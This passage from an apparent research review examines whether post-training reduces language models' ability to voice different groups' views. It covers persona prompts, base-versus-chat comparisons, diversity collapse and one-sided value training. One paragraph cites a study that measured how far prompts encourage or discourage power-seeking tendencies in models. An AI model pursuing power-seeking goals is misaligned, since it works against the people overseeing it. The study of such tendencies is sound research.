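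Wang and colleagues also fitted a regression to the same profiles and earlier answers, and it reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes. The prompts therefore contained enough information to recover most of the differences in attitudes. But the regression, unlike the chat models, had learnt from other people's answers to the questions it was predicting, so its success doesn't show that the models knew these attitudes and failed to express them. A model would flatten differences in attitudes if post-training discouraged it from linking religion or ethnicity to opinions, but also if its training text contained more about what rich people own than about what Catholics think of pensions.

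Average agreement would have hidden most of this. When the prompt contained no earlier answers, adding a profile improved the estimates for the whole population by 8 to 10 points, whether the profile was the respondent's own or a stranger's. Some of GPT-4's large gain from persona prompts on OpinionQA may also come from mentioning *any* group, which would turn a request for an opinion into a question about a population.

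Results from three commercial models, tested only on the Pew survey, give some reason to expect newer systems to do better. When predicting individual answers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra gained about twice as much from the respondent's record as the median open model did. But the best of all the models reproduced only about 60% of the group differences.

### Longer personas and earlier answers

A longer description of a person doesn't help unless it contains something relevant. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. They then used 30 matching personas to simulate each demographic group in five survey datasets. These personas rarely beat a prompt that gave a single attribute, such as "You are Male".

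Lee and colleagues also had Claude invent personas for each group from its own knowledge. This works as a control, since such personas can't contain anything the model didn't already have. If the model only needed a richer cue, the invented personas should have helped, but they beat the single attribute on just one of the five datasets. The single attribute did better than "You are from USA" on two datasets, worse on two and the same on one. We can't tell from average errors alone whether the model ignored the attribute or the groups differed too little for it to matter.

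Real answers from the same survey did help. Lee and colleagues built personas from 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and tested them on the rest. The error fell from 0.131 to 0.111, from 0.147 to 0.139 and from 0.169 to 0.153 in three splits. The personas did better than the single attribute once they drew on at least 40% of the questions. Because invented detail mostly failed, this gain seems to come more from new information than from cueing knowledge the model already had.

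Matching errors can also make a persona look useless. Lee and colleagues' system inferred each person's demographics from their behaviour and sometimes put a persona in the wrong group. For one source of personas, matching by true demographics cut the error on the General Social Survey from 0.184 to 0.159, with no change to the model or the persona text.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Most of the evidence suggests that asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't help it represent a group's views, although reasoning might help it work out those views from facts it knows. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, told four open models to consider several viewpoints before answering. Compared with direct prompting, this increased the error on GlobalOpinionQA for three of the four models, and on a subset of health and environment questions for all four. *Beyond Averages*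 (2026) found that explicit reasoning prompts steadily worsened the match with the distribution of human answers. It suggests that writing out an argument commits the model to one justification and so narrows its answers.

Narrower answers should do less harm when the test scores one answer per person, but reasoning didn't help there either. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the Pew Research Center found similar match rates at low, medium and high reasoning settings. However, *Beyond Demographics* (2025) claims a 10% improvement over existing methods on the World Values Survey from a multi-stage reasoning procedure based on personality types. The procedure also adds assumptions about personality and stress, so the gain can't be credited to reasoning alone.

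Wu and colleagues did better by generating many viewpoints for each demographic group and averaging the answers. For Phi-3.5, the error fell from 0.418 with direct prompting to 0.267. But weighting the groups by their estimated share of the population gave a slightly worse result (0.275) than weighting them equally. Much of the benefit may therefore come from spreading out overconfident answers, in which case it would again be weak evidence of what the model knows about any particular group.

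### What success and failure show

If a new prompt improves the answers, the model can express views other than its default without any change to its weights. How strongly this suggests that the model already had knowledge of the group's views depends on how much information the prompt supplied. A group's name supplies almost none, so if the model correctly distinguishes two named groups, that is good evidence that the knowledge was already there. Five of the group's own answers supply much more, so an improvement from them is weak evidence without the controls described above.

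A null result may only mean that the prompt was poor. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) had 36 models write tweets from a liberal or a conservative standpoint and compared their emotional tone with that of real tweets. Asking for a political standpoint changed the tone of the tweets from most chat models but almost no base models. He and colleagues do not rule out that their prompts for the base models were at fault, even though they wrote ten versions.

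A tester can check whether a prompt that fails for some groups works for others. If it produces correct differences between income groups but none between religious groups, on the same model and in the same format, clumsy wording is a less likely explanation. The model may lack knowledge about religious groups, or it may have a trained disposition against attributing opinions to them. To help separate these explanations, the tester can add the groups' true answers to closely related questions to the prompt. If the model still gives Catholics and atheists the same answer, missing knowledge is a less likely cause. The model may still lack the skill to use the added answers, and more prompting will not easily distinguish that from a read-out failure or a trained disposition.

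## Comparing a chat model with its base model

If no prompt gets a chat model to voice a group's views, the model may never have learnt them. Testing its base model can help to settle whether it did. Both models went through the same pretraining, so if prompts can steer the base model towards the group's views but can't steer the chat model, the likely cause is post-training. This comparison isolates the effect of post-training better than comparing chat models from different developers, such as the Gemma and Llama models in Kabir's study of refusals, because those also differ in their pretraining.

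| Why the chat model fails | What to expect from its base model |
|---|---|
| It never learnt the group's views | It fails too |
| It learnt them, but post-training erased them | It succeeds |
| It has a trained disposition not to voice them | It succeeds |
| It has a read-out failure that dates from pretraining | It fails too |
| It has a read-out failure that post-training caused | It succeeds |
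| The prompt or answer format suits only the base model | It succeeds |

If the base model can be steered to voice a group's views, that is therefore evidence against two explanations of the chat model's failure: that it lacks the knowledge, and that it was already unable to express that knowledge before chat training. Four explanations remain. If both models fail, we learn less than the table suggests, because the prompt may not have made the task clear enough for the base model.

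### The Spectrum Suite comparison

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on Spectrum Suite, a collection of over 90 tasks from more than 40 data sources. In many tasks, the model is given some of one person's survey answers, film ratings or judgements about hateful comments and has to predict that person's next one. In others, it has to produce the next item in a series of poems or random numbers. Each prompt describes the task and then adds examples one at a time.

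Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt. In *capability elicitation*, the examples bring out something the model can already do. A few labelled film reviews indicate that the task is to judge sentiment, but they don't change which reviews are positive. In *in-context steerability*, the examples have to override the model's prior expectations. A model can't learn from pretraining how one particular person feels about immigration, so it has to start with many possible people and narrow them down as the answers come in.

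They repeated the experiment on eight general capability datasets, including exam questions, reading comprehension and film review sentiment. Each comparison in the table covers one model family on one task. *Loss* is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer.

| Measure | Comparisons | Chat model worse | No significant difference | Chat model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
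| Accuracy, Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Accuracy, capability datasets | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| Loss on fixed options, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on fixed options, Llama | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Loss on free text, all three families | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |

The results in each of the two accuracy rows add up to one less than the stated total. For Spectrum Suite, the total is probably 75, because there are also 75 loss comparisons on fixed options. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches.

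The contrast with the capability datasets tests whether instruction tuning made the models worse at reading long lists of examples, or whether the prompts were unsuitable for chat models. Either problem should have lowered accuracy on both kinds of task. But a model can answer an exam question correctly while ignoring every example in the prompt, so the contrast doesn't rule out that post-training made the models less responsive to examples of any kind, with accuracy falling only where the examples matter. One way to check would be to swap the labels in a sentiment task, so that good reviews are labelled "negative" in the examples, and see whether the chat model follows them as readily as its base model does.

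A count of significant differences also doesn't show how large they are. These are the results for predicting one person's answers to the World Values Survey:

| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | Loss, base → chat | Calibration error, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 | 0.015 → 0.223 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 | 0.020 → 0.191 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 | 0.012 → 0.024 |

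Accuracy fell by about two percentage points at most. Averaged over the models and the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues held out for testing, the chat models were about 1% less accurate than the base models in relative terms. Post-training made these models slightly worse at this kind of steering, but a drop this small could not make a steerable model give the same answer for Democrats and Republicans.

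These tasks also differ from the ones that prompted the question. They mostly steer a model towards an individual by showing it that person's answers, which give it new information. A chat model could do worse because it learns less from examples, even if it withholds nothing it knows about conservatives or Catholics. To find out whether it withholds such knowledge, a tester would have to give both models a group's name and little else.

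### Why loss rose more than accuracy

For a single answer, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. Accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first. Suppose two models always rank the same option first, out of four, and are right 42% of the time. One gives its first choice a probability of 0.42 and splits the rest evenly, for an average loss of 1.32. The other gives its first choice 0.98 and also splits the rest evenly, for an average loss of 2.91. The second model's loss is higher because, when its first choice is wrong, it has given the person's actual answer a probability of less than 0.01.

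Something like this happened to Gemma and Qwen, whose calibration error (the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right) rose on all five held-out multiple-choice tasks. Llama's calibration error fell on four of the five, so overconfidence doesn't explain why its loss rose on some tasks.

If a model only becomes uniformly more confident, its loss can rise while its first choices, and therefore its accuracy, stay the same. The rise in loss for Gemma and Qwen is therefore weaker evidence of lost steerability than its size suggests. The smaller falls in accuracy are more informative because a uniform increase in confidence can't explain them. Flattening both models' probabilities, as Meister and colleagues did, would show how much of the rise in loss remains after removing general overconfidence.

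Sorensen and colleagues also asked the models to match whole distributions of answers, this time without examples. They measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On country-specific survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, the error rose from base to chat model, from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama. The chat model did worse in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. They attribute this largely to the chat models' "spiky" distributions, in which one answer takes most of the probability. The same thing happened when Gemma and Qwen had to match draws from an urn, a task that involves no one's views.

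### Less varied answers and less steerable ones

Many studies report that post-training makes a model's answers less diverse, and it is tempting to count them as evidence about steerability. But diversity is how much the answers to *one* prompt vary, while steerability depends on how the answers change when the prompt names a different group. If *Y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and *G* is the group named in the prompt, the total variation splits into two parts:

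Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *G*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *G*]).

The first part is the diversity within each prompt, and the second is the difference between groups. A model that always answers yes as a Democrat and no as a Republican has no diversity within each prompt and the largest possible difference between groups. If it answers yes half the time as either, the reverse is true. Sampling the same prompt many times measures only the first part.

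Losing diversity can still change group separation. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another agree with a statement, and a model estimates both figures correctly but always gives the most likely answer. It answers yes for both groups, so its separation drops from 1 to 0. If the true figures are 70% and 30%, it answers yes for the first group and no for the second, and its separation rises to 2.5. Overconfidence can therefore look like lost steerability when two groups share a majority view, and like stereotyping when they don't. On the Pew questions that Dierking and colleagues used, the two groups' majorities always disagreed, so overconfidence alone could not have led a model that knew both groups' views to answer the same way for both.

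Some of the clearest evidence of lost diversity comes from tasks that don't involve opinions. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama-3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and their distributions were roughly ten or more times further from uniform than the base model's. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference.

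The models also played hide-and-seek against an opponent that could see their probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. A perfectly unpredictable player would win about 86% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5% of the time, while its post-trained versions won between 31% and 53%. Post-training may therefore be part of why chat models have trouble sampling from distributions they can describe.

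Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) came closer to the question of group views in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, which tested whether a model's simulated people differ from one another. In one of their two experiments, they gave each model 150 prompts. In one condition, the prompts described people of different race, gender, age, home town and occupation. They asked each simulated person twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. If the population consists of distinct individuals, two answers from one person should be more alike than answers from two people. None of the ten models matched human diversity on this kind of measure, and the models trained on preferences were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that training.

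Only one of this study's five pairs includes a true base model (Llama 2, paired with Llama 2 Chat), although people cite the study as a comparison of models before and after alignment. In the other four, the "non-aligned" model had already been through instruction tuning. The results are therefore better evidence about learning from preferences than about post-training as a whole. Colour associations are also very different from political opinions, though the design would be easy to adapt to a survey.

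Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the lost diversity was not worth having. They drew five answers per question from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. The base model's answers mostly argued for one side each. The chat model more often presented both sides, and its five answers to a question resembled one another more. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, information that appeared only in the base model's answers tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that the model had moved from distributional to Overton pluralism, since a single answer covered what had previously taken several.

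They did not study diversity of opinion tied to identity, which they say is a different matter. The shift they found could even reduce steerability. A balanced overview is a reasonable default, but a model that gives the same overview when told to answer as a committed opponent of gun control has failed to follow the instruction. A measure that rewards covering both sides would still score that answer highly.

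### Which stage of post-training reduces diversity

Comparing a base model with the finished chat model can't show at which stage of training the change happened. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined the intermediate stages using 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage.

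| After this stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

The Think version reasons step by step before it answers, and its fine-tuning examples came from only two other models. The Instruct version answers directly and learnt from a wider mix of sources. Both lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning, but preference optimisation took a further 23 points from Instruct and only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data, which left Think with little diversity for the second stage to remove. Switching off Think's reasoning didn't bring the diversity back, which suggests that the loss is in the weights and isn't caused by the step-by-step reasoning.

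The two versions are not independent, however, because the developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the already fine-tuned Think model. The full sequence for Instruct is therefore 100%, 38%, 62%, 39%, 34%, and its fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% to 62%. This shows that a later stage can undo part of an earlier loss. Because the fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples, though, we can't tell whether it restored old behaviour or taught new behaviour.

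Six other versions skipped the first two stages and were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but were much less accurate (50–61% on school maths problems, against 93% for Think). Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make answers uniform. But most of these versions were rewarded for things like correct maths or working code, so their results provide little evidence about rewards based on which answers people prefer.

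Some of the diversity was lost only because there were fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers, under 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. They couldn't do this for contested questions, which have no answer key. On PRISM, a set of value-laden conversations, Think's diversity of meaning fell by 78%, but its answers to the same prompt still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues can't say whether these contradictions reflected different stances or incoherence, and they warn against equating diverse outputs with diverse perspectives.

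### Prompts that suit one model and not the other

A base model continues text and doesn't reliably obey requests, so a fair test often needs a different prompt for each model. That makes it hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or from the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) tested how much a short addition to the prompt could encourage or discourage goals such as gaining power, which are useful for almost any other purpose. The base models were less steerable. The difference between the encouraging and discouraging prompts was 35 percentage points for the base version of Qwen3-30B and 79 for the instruction-tuned version. For the 4-billion-parameter models, it was 42 and 68. Similarly, He et al. found that requesting a political standpoint didn't change the tone of most base models' tweets.

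These results don't necessarily conflict with Spectrum Suite, which steered models mainly by example. Sorensen and colleagues show how much this matters in a separate test, where they gave each model 100 attempts at simple open-ended requests, such as naming a US state or a prime number, and counted the different valid answers.

| Prompt | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 |
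| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

The chat models did twice as well with only a description, because most of what the base models wrote was invalid, but the base models did almost twice as well with three examples. A researcher who tried only one kind of prompt would have confidently favored one type of model or the other, depending on the prompt. Invalid answers also affect the results on matching distributions, where the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers. The scoring rescaled that half to 100%, so the scores show only how well the base models do when they give a valid answer.

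In the main Spectrum Suite comparison, Sorensen and colleagues tried three prompt templates on each chat model and kept the best, but used only one for the base models. This favours the chat models, so it can't explain why they did worse. Llama gives the cleanest comparison because its chat model did best with the same template the base model used. Llama's loss also rose least from base to chat. That may only reflect differences in post-training, but it is a reason to be careful with the much larger effects in Gemma and Qwen.

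The best design would run every template on both models, using one set of questions to choose templates and another to score them. It would also include a group that should be easy for both models. If the base model can't distinguish even that group from the general public, its failure on a harder group is not evidence that it lacks knowledge.

### What changed between the two models

Even with a fair prompt, the comparison covers several changes at once. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, adopt an assistant's manner and refuse some requests, and it usually rewards single correct answers. Any of these could reduce steerability. Sorensen and colleagues offer three guesses to explain their results: the expectations learned in tuning may be too strong for examples to override, the models may have been trained too heavily on tasks with one right answer, or they may have been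 fitted too closely to particular benchmarks. None of these involves a reluctance to voice certain opinions. A fall in steerability after post-training is therefore not yet evidence of political or cultural suppression. To establish that, researchers need experiments that change one part of the training at a time.

Base models also differ in how well they follow instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 73%, against 44% for Gemma's and 30% for Llama's. The chat versions scored between 79% and 87%. A base model that scores as high as Qwen's may have been pretrained on a good deal of assistant-style text. If so, comparing it with its chat version misses any effect that this text had on how readily it voices other groups' views.

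### Erased or still there

Suppose a study avoids all these problems and finds that the base model voices a group's views but the chat model doesn't. The chat model may still have the ability but tend not to use it, or post-training may have erased the ability, in which case the chat model lacks a capability that its base model had. The base model would be steerable in either case, so the comparison doesn't favour either explanation.

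There is some theoretical reason to expect a chat model to keep its base model's ability to voice other groups' views, because the ideal solution for reward-based training makes disfavoured answers rare without eliminating them. But supervised fine-tuning has no built-in penalty for drifting from the starting model, and real networks can overwrite what they have learnt. Lake and colleagues found that a base model can closely imitate its chat version with the right prompt, and they take this as evidence that post-training mostly selects from what is already in the base model. However, their best imitations came from prompts that included a summary of the chat model's own answer, so the base model had help with the content. The experiment also shows only that the base model could already do what the chat model does, which leaves open whether the chat model has kept the base model's abilities.

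Only tests on the chat model itself can show whether it is still able to voice the group's views. It might pass a recognition test for the group, or voice those views again after a small fine-tune. Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues' training method, is one way to attempt such a recovery on a larger scale.

Researchers can't make this comparison for many widely used assistants, because developers of closed models seldom release the base model. One reason to withhold it, according to Sorensen and colleagues, is that a base model will try to follow any description or set of examples, including those for content the developer wants to block. The evidence therefore comes from open models, mostly small ones. The models in Spectrum Suite had 8 to 14 billion parameters, Lake, Murthy and Karouzos and their colleagues used models with about 7 billion, and only West and Potts went up to 70 billion.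 Another developer's open base model can't substitute for an unreleased one, because it brings back the differences in pretraining that the comparison was meant to remove.

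## Training a model towards one view and watching what is lost

A base model and its chat version differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which part of post-training makes a model harder to steer. Dierking and colleagues therefore take a model that can answer from either side of an issue, train it towards one side only, and test it at intervals to see whether it can still answer from the other. At least one of their starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already a chat model, so the experiment adds one-sided training and doesn't reconstruct the original post-training.

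### Six value dimensions, one side at a time

The questions come from *CDEval*, a benchmark by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-4 write 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions, and checked them by hand. The questions cover six dimensions that Geert Hofstede used to describe differences between national cultures.

| Dimension | One side | The other side |
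|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Give everyone an equal say and question authority | Accept hierarchy and defer to leaders |
| Individualism | Put loyalty to the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave travel plans open | Set the itinerary in advance |
| Achievement | Prefer cooperation, care and quality of life | Prefer competition, status and material success |
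| Long-term orientation | Favour tradition and present obligations | Favour thrift and future benefits |
| Indulgence | Restrain desires | Give weight to leisure and enjoyment |

Both actions are reasonable on every question, and the same two outlooks recur across topics. Dierking and colleagues could therefore train on some topics and test on others. They kept all the questions about work and family for testing, along with a third of the questions on the other five topics, which left 1,417 for training and 1,536 for testing. They trained each model in twelve separate runs per method, one for each side of each dimension.

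The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on Llama-3.1. For DPO and RLHF, they assigned the "human" preference labels themselves. No training prompt named a perspective. Each model learnt to give one side's answer when asked what it would do.

The tests measure three things:

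- *Default*: the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained side when the prompt names no perspective.
- *Steerability*: the share on which it follows both sides. One prompt describes the first side as a decision principle and insists that the model obey it, and another does the same for the second side. The model has to prefer the matching answer both times.
- *Recognition*: the share on which it can say which answer fits each principle. The prompt states that this is not a question about the model's own preference. Again, the model has to be right for both sides.

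Dierking and colleagues average the probabilities of the answer letters over both answer orders. A model that always chooses the same side scores 0% on steerability and recognition.

The steering prompt describes the requested outlook, such as prioritising individual autonomy, so missing knowledge of a group can't explain a failure on these questions. The model could still lack the skill of matching an answer to a stated view.

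### What supervised fine-tuning did

Before training, Llama-3.1 had a steerability of 88% and a recognition score of 76%. After three passes through the training questions, it preferred by default the trained side on 100% of the test questions, while its steerability had fallen to 0.9% and its recognition score to 11%. When steering failed, the model chose the trained side's answer whichever principle it was given.

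Most of this happened quickly. After 48 updates, each using one question in one answer order, steerability had already fallen to 27%. A few dozen examples were enough to change the model's leanings significantly on these two-option questions, although Wang, Zhu and their co-authors had speculated that changing a model's cultural leanings that much might take a substantial amount of data.

The change also spread to work and family, the two topics left out of training, where steerability ended at about 1%. Llama was trained to write out the chosen action as a sentence but tested on answering with a letter, so it hadn't merely memorised a form of reply. It seems to have learnt to favour one side of the underlying value, even when prompted not to. Rewarding one side on neutral prompts clearly affected its answers to prompts that name a perspective, though in theory it need not have.

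Some of the trained models put almost no probability on either letter, so their low steerability could be a measurement artifact. But in the six Llama runs that kept at least 80% of their probability on the letters, steerability was still no higher than 0.9%. Each configuration had only one run, so the experiment can't show how much the results vary by chance, though all twelve Llama runs moved in the same direction.

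### How a small reward gap becomes a near-certain preference

RLHF and DPO, unlike supervised fine-tuning, penalise drift from the starting model. For each prompt *x*, their ideal solution is the model π that maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) · KL(π(· | *x*) ‖ π₀(· | *x*)),

where *r* is the reward for answer *y*, the average is over the answers π gives, and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀ and is zero when the two are identical. A larger β makes moving away cheaper.

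To solve this for one prompt, add a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero:

*r*(*y*) − (1/β) · [log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + β*r*(*y*) + a constant, so each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(β*r*) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation but multiplies the penalty by β, so the factor becomes exp(*r*/β). A large β therefore means strong pressure here but weak pressure in that paper, and comparing papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

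For two answers A and B, the solution becomes

log[π(A)/π(B)] = log[π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + β · [*r*(A) − *r*(B)].

Training adds a fixed amount, proportional to β, to the log-odds. The table shows the probability of A in the ideal solution when A earns 0.01 more reward than B.

| β | If A began at 50% | If A began at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 21% |
| 20 | 55% | 23% |
| 100 | 73% | 40% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 97% |
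| 1,000 | 99.995% | 99.98% |

A gap of 0.01 is realistic. When Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on labels that favoured one side on 55% of the questions and the other side on 45%, the typical gap between the scores of the two answers was 0.01 or less. At β = 1,000, the models trained with these reward models preferred the majority's side by default on 70% of the test questions, well short of the ideal solution, partly because the reward models often favoured the minority's side. When the labels were split 75 to 25, the reward models favoured the majority's answer on nearly every question, and the default reached 93%. Unanimous labels produced 92%, so the quarter of labels that favoured the other side made no visible difference to the default.

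### One-sided defaults without lost steerability

The DPO runs show that a model can learn a one-sided default and still take the other side when told to, if the training pressure is light enough. GPT-4.1 mini almost always preferred the trained side after training at every β tested. Its steerability and recognition fell below 25% at β = 20, but both stayed above 80% at β = 0.5.

The RLHF results are less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell at every β, and faster at higher values. For free-text answers, a second model rated how well they followed the instruction, from 1 to 7. Here the least steerable models were among those trained with the weakest pressure. The average rating fell from 6.28 before training to 4.31 at β = 10, but only to 5.38 at β = 1,000. At β = 10 the default had hardly moved towards the trained side (57% on average), so a strong one-sided preference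 can't be the main reason for the loss of steerability.

General damage is a more likely explanation. In these runs, the reward and the KL penalty applied only to the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so nothing restrained changes in the rest of the model's behaviour. By the end of the β = 10 runs, the models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, and the judge accepted only 69% of their free-text answers as valid. A control run with labels split evenly between the two sides would show how much steerability this kind of training destroys when it favours neither side.

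Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to stop the default from becoming one-sided. Their *stance-distribution matching* lets the developer set how often each side should appear and penalizes the model when its answers depart from that target. In theory, this changes how often each side appears but not the mix of answers within each side. In two trial runs, they rewarded one side of one dimension while setting a target for another. The rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% of default choices in one run and from 82% to 91% in the other. On the dimension with a target, divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67, respectively. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method also preserves steerability.

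### "Can't" and "won't"

The recognition test is meant to separate "won't" failures, where the model recognises the right answers but doesn't give them when told to, from "can't" failures, where it does neither. The recognition and steering prompts contain the same principle, question and answers, and differ mainly in the task.

Most failures were "can't" failures. At the end of supervised fine-tuning, Llama recognised both answers on 11% of the questions and followed both principles on 0.9%. So at least 88% of the questions must be "can't" failures, and at most 11% can be "won't" failures. Recognition and steerability tended to fall together during training.

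This result isn't enough to show that one-sided training destroyed a capability, so the name "can't" is too strong. Training taught the model to choose one side's answer from a pair. In the recognition test, the model again chooses from the same kind of pair, so the habit may carry over, whatever the prompt says about the model's own preference.

The log-odds show how this could happen without any loss of understanding. Suppose that before training, the log-odds of the first side's answer are +2 when the prompt describes the first side and −2 when it describes the second. The model gives the right answer about 88% of the time in each case, and passes. Now suppose training adds 5 to the log-odds on every prompt. They become +7 and +3, so the model usually gives the first side's answer in both cases and fails. Changing the description still moves the log-odds by 4, so the model responds to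 the principle as much as before, but this is no longer enough to change its usual answer.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) found that a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates on a new one. Retraining the model on half of the old material also brought back its accuracy on the other half, which suggests that it still knew the facts.

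Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how such knowledge can become hidden. They trained a small model on facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on facts about new people, using only half of the possible answers. Recall then collapsed for old facts whose answers were in the other half. The fine-tuning had moved the model's internal states for all the old facts in the same direction, which favoured the new answers. Subtracting the average change from the model's output scores removed the collapse, leaving only a slow decline specific to each fact. In a pretrained model with a billion parameters, removing a single direction from each weight update brought back most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing.

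One-sided value training resembles this setup, since the prompts share a format and the correct answers all lie on one side. However, Palit and colleagues tested facts rather than values, and only in one pretrained model. Their method suggests a direct check on the "can't" reading. A researcher could take the log-odds from the recognition test, subtract the average change since the start of training, and score the answers again. If recognition returned, the model would have been distinguishing the two principles all along.

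### The models could still argue the other side

The free-text results give stronger evidence that some of the ability survived. Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options, told Llama to answer from the opposing side's point of view, and had GPT-5.6-Luna rate the position of each answer. In the table, 7 means the answer is fully on the side that training opposed, 4 is neutral, and 1 is fully on the trained side. The last column shows how far the instruction moved the answer, as a share of the distance to 7.

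| Updates | Multiple-choice steerability | Free text, no instruction | Free text, told to take the opposing side | Share of available distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 | 76% |
| 48 | 27% | 2.46 | 5.94 | 77% |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 1.89 | 4.89 | 59% |
| End of training | 0.9% | 1.91 | 5.12 | 63% |

After 48 updates, multiple-choice steerability had fallen by 61 points, but the instruction still moved the model's free-text answers by the same share of the available distance. The model's default had shifted, but its response to the instruction had not weakened. After 1,314 updates, the model almost never chose the opposing answer from a pair, but the answers it wrote itself still leaned towards the opposing side on average, so it could still tell what the opposing view called for.

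The share of the distance covered also fell from 76% to around 60%, which a shift in the default alone doesn't explain, so the model did lose some steerability. GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its free-text steerability until the last two checkpoints, then declined too. These figures rest on a model's ratings of one answer per question and leave out invalid answers. But the answers didn't just repeat the description of the view, because the prompt told the model not to and the judge rejected answers that never engaged with the situation in the question.

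Wang and colleagues saw a similar difference between formats when they built CDEval. GPT-4 showed clear leanings when it had to choose between two actions, but it gave balanced answers to about five-sixths of the 60 questions from which they removed the options. A forced choice can make a preference look more absolute than it is in ordinary writing.

### Training only on recognition

Dierking and colleagues then tried to restore steerability to the Llama models that had lost it. They trained these models only on the recognition task, using both sides of the original training questions. The prompts contained no instruction to follow a principle.

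| Llama-3.1, test questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The first default figure is 50% because the average includes a run towards each side.)

Both abilities recovered after a small number of updates, including on the topics that training had left out. Free-text steerability rose from its starting level of 6.28 to 6.63. Most models kept their trained default, though one of the two runs on long-term orientation preferred the trained side on only 35% of questions afterwards. Some models also had trouble giving valid answers afterwards. Seven of the twelve put less than 20% of their probability on the answer letters, and one gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time. In the five runs where the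 letter probabilities are more trustworthy, steerability still averaged 95%.

This recovery makes it unlikely that the first round of training had erased the ability. It also suggests that developers can restore steerability without giving up the default they wanted. But as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish that the models had become unsteerable because they could no longer recognise the right answer. They point out that the recognition and steering prompts are so similar that training on one could directly improve the other.

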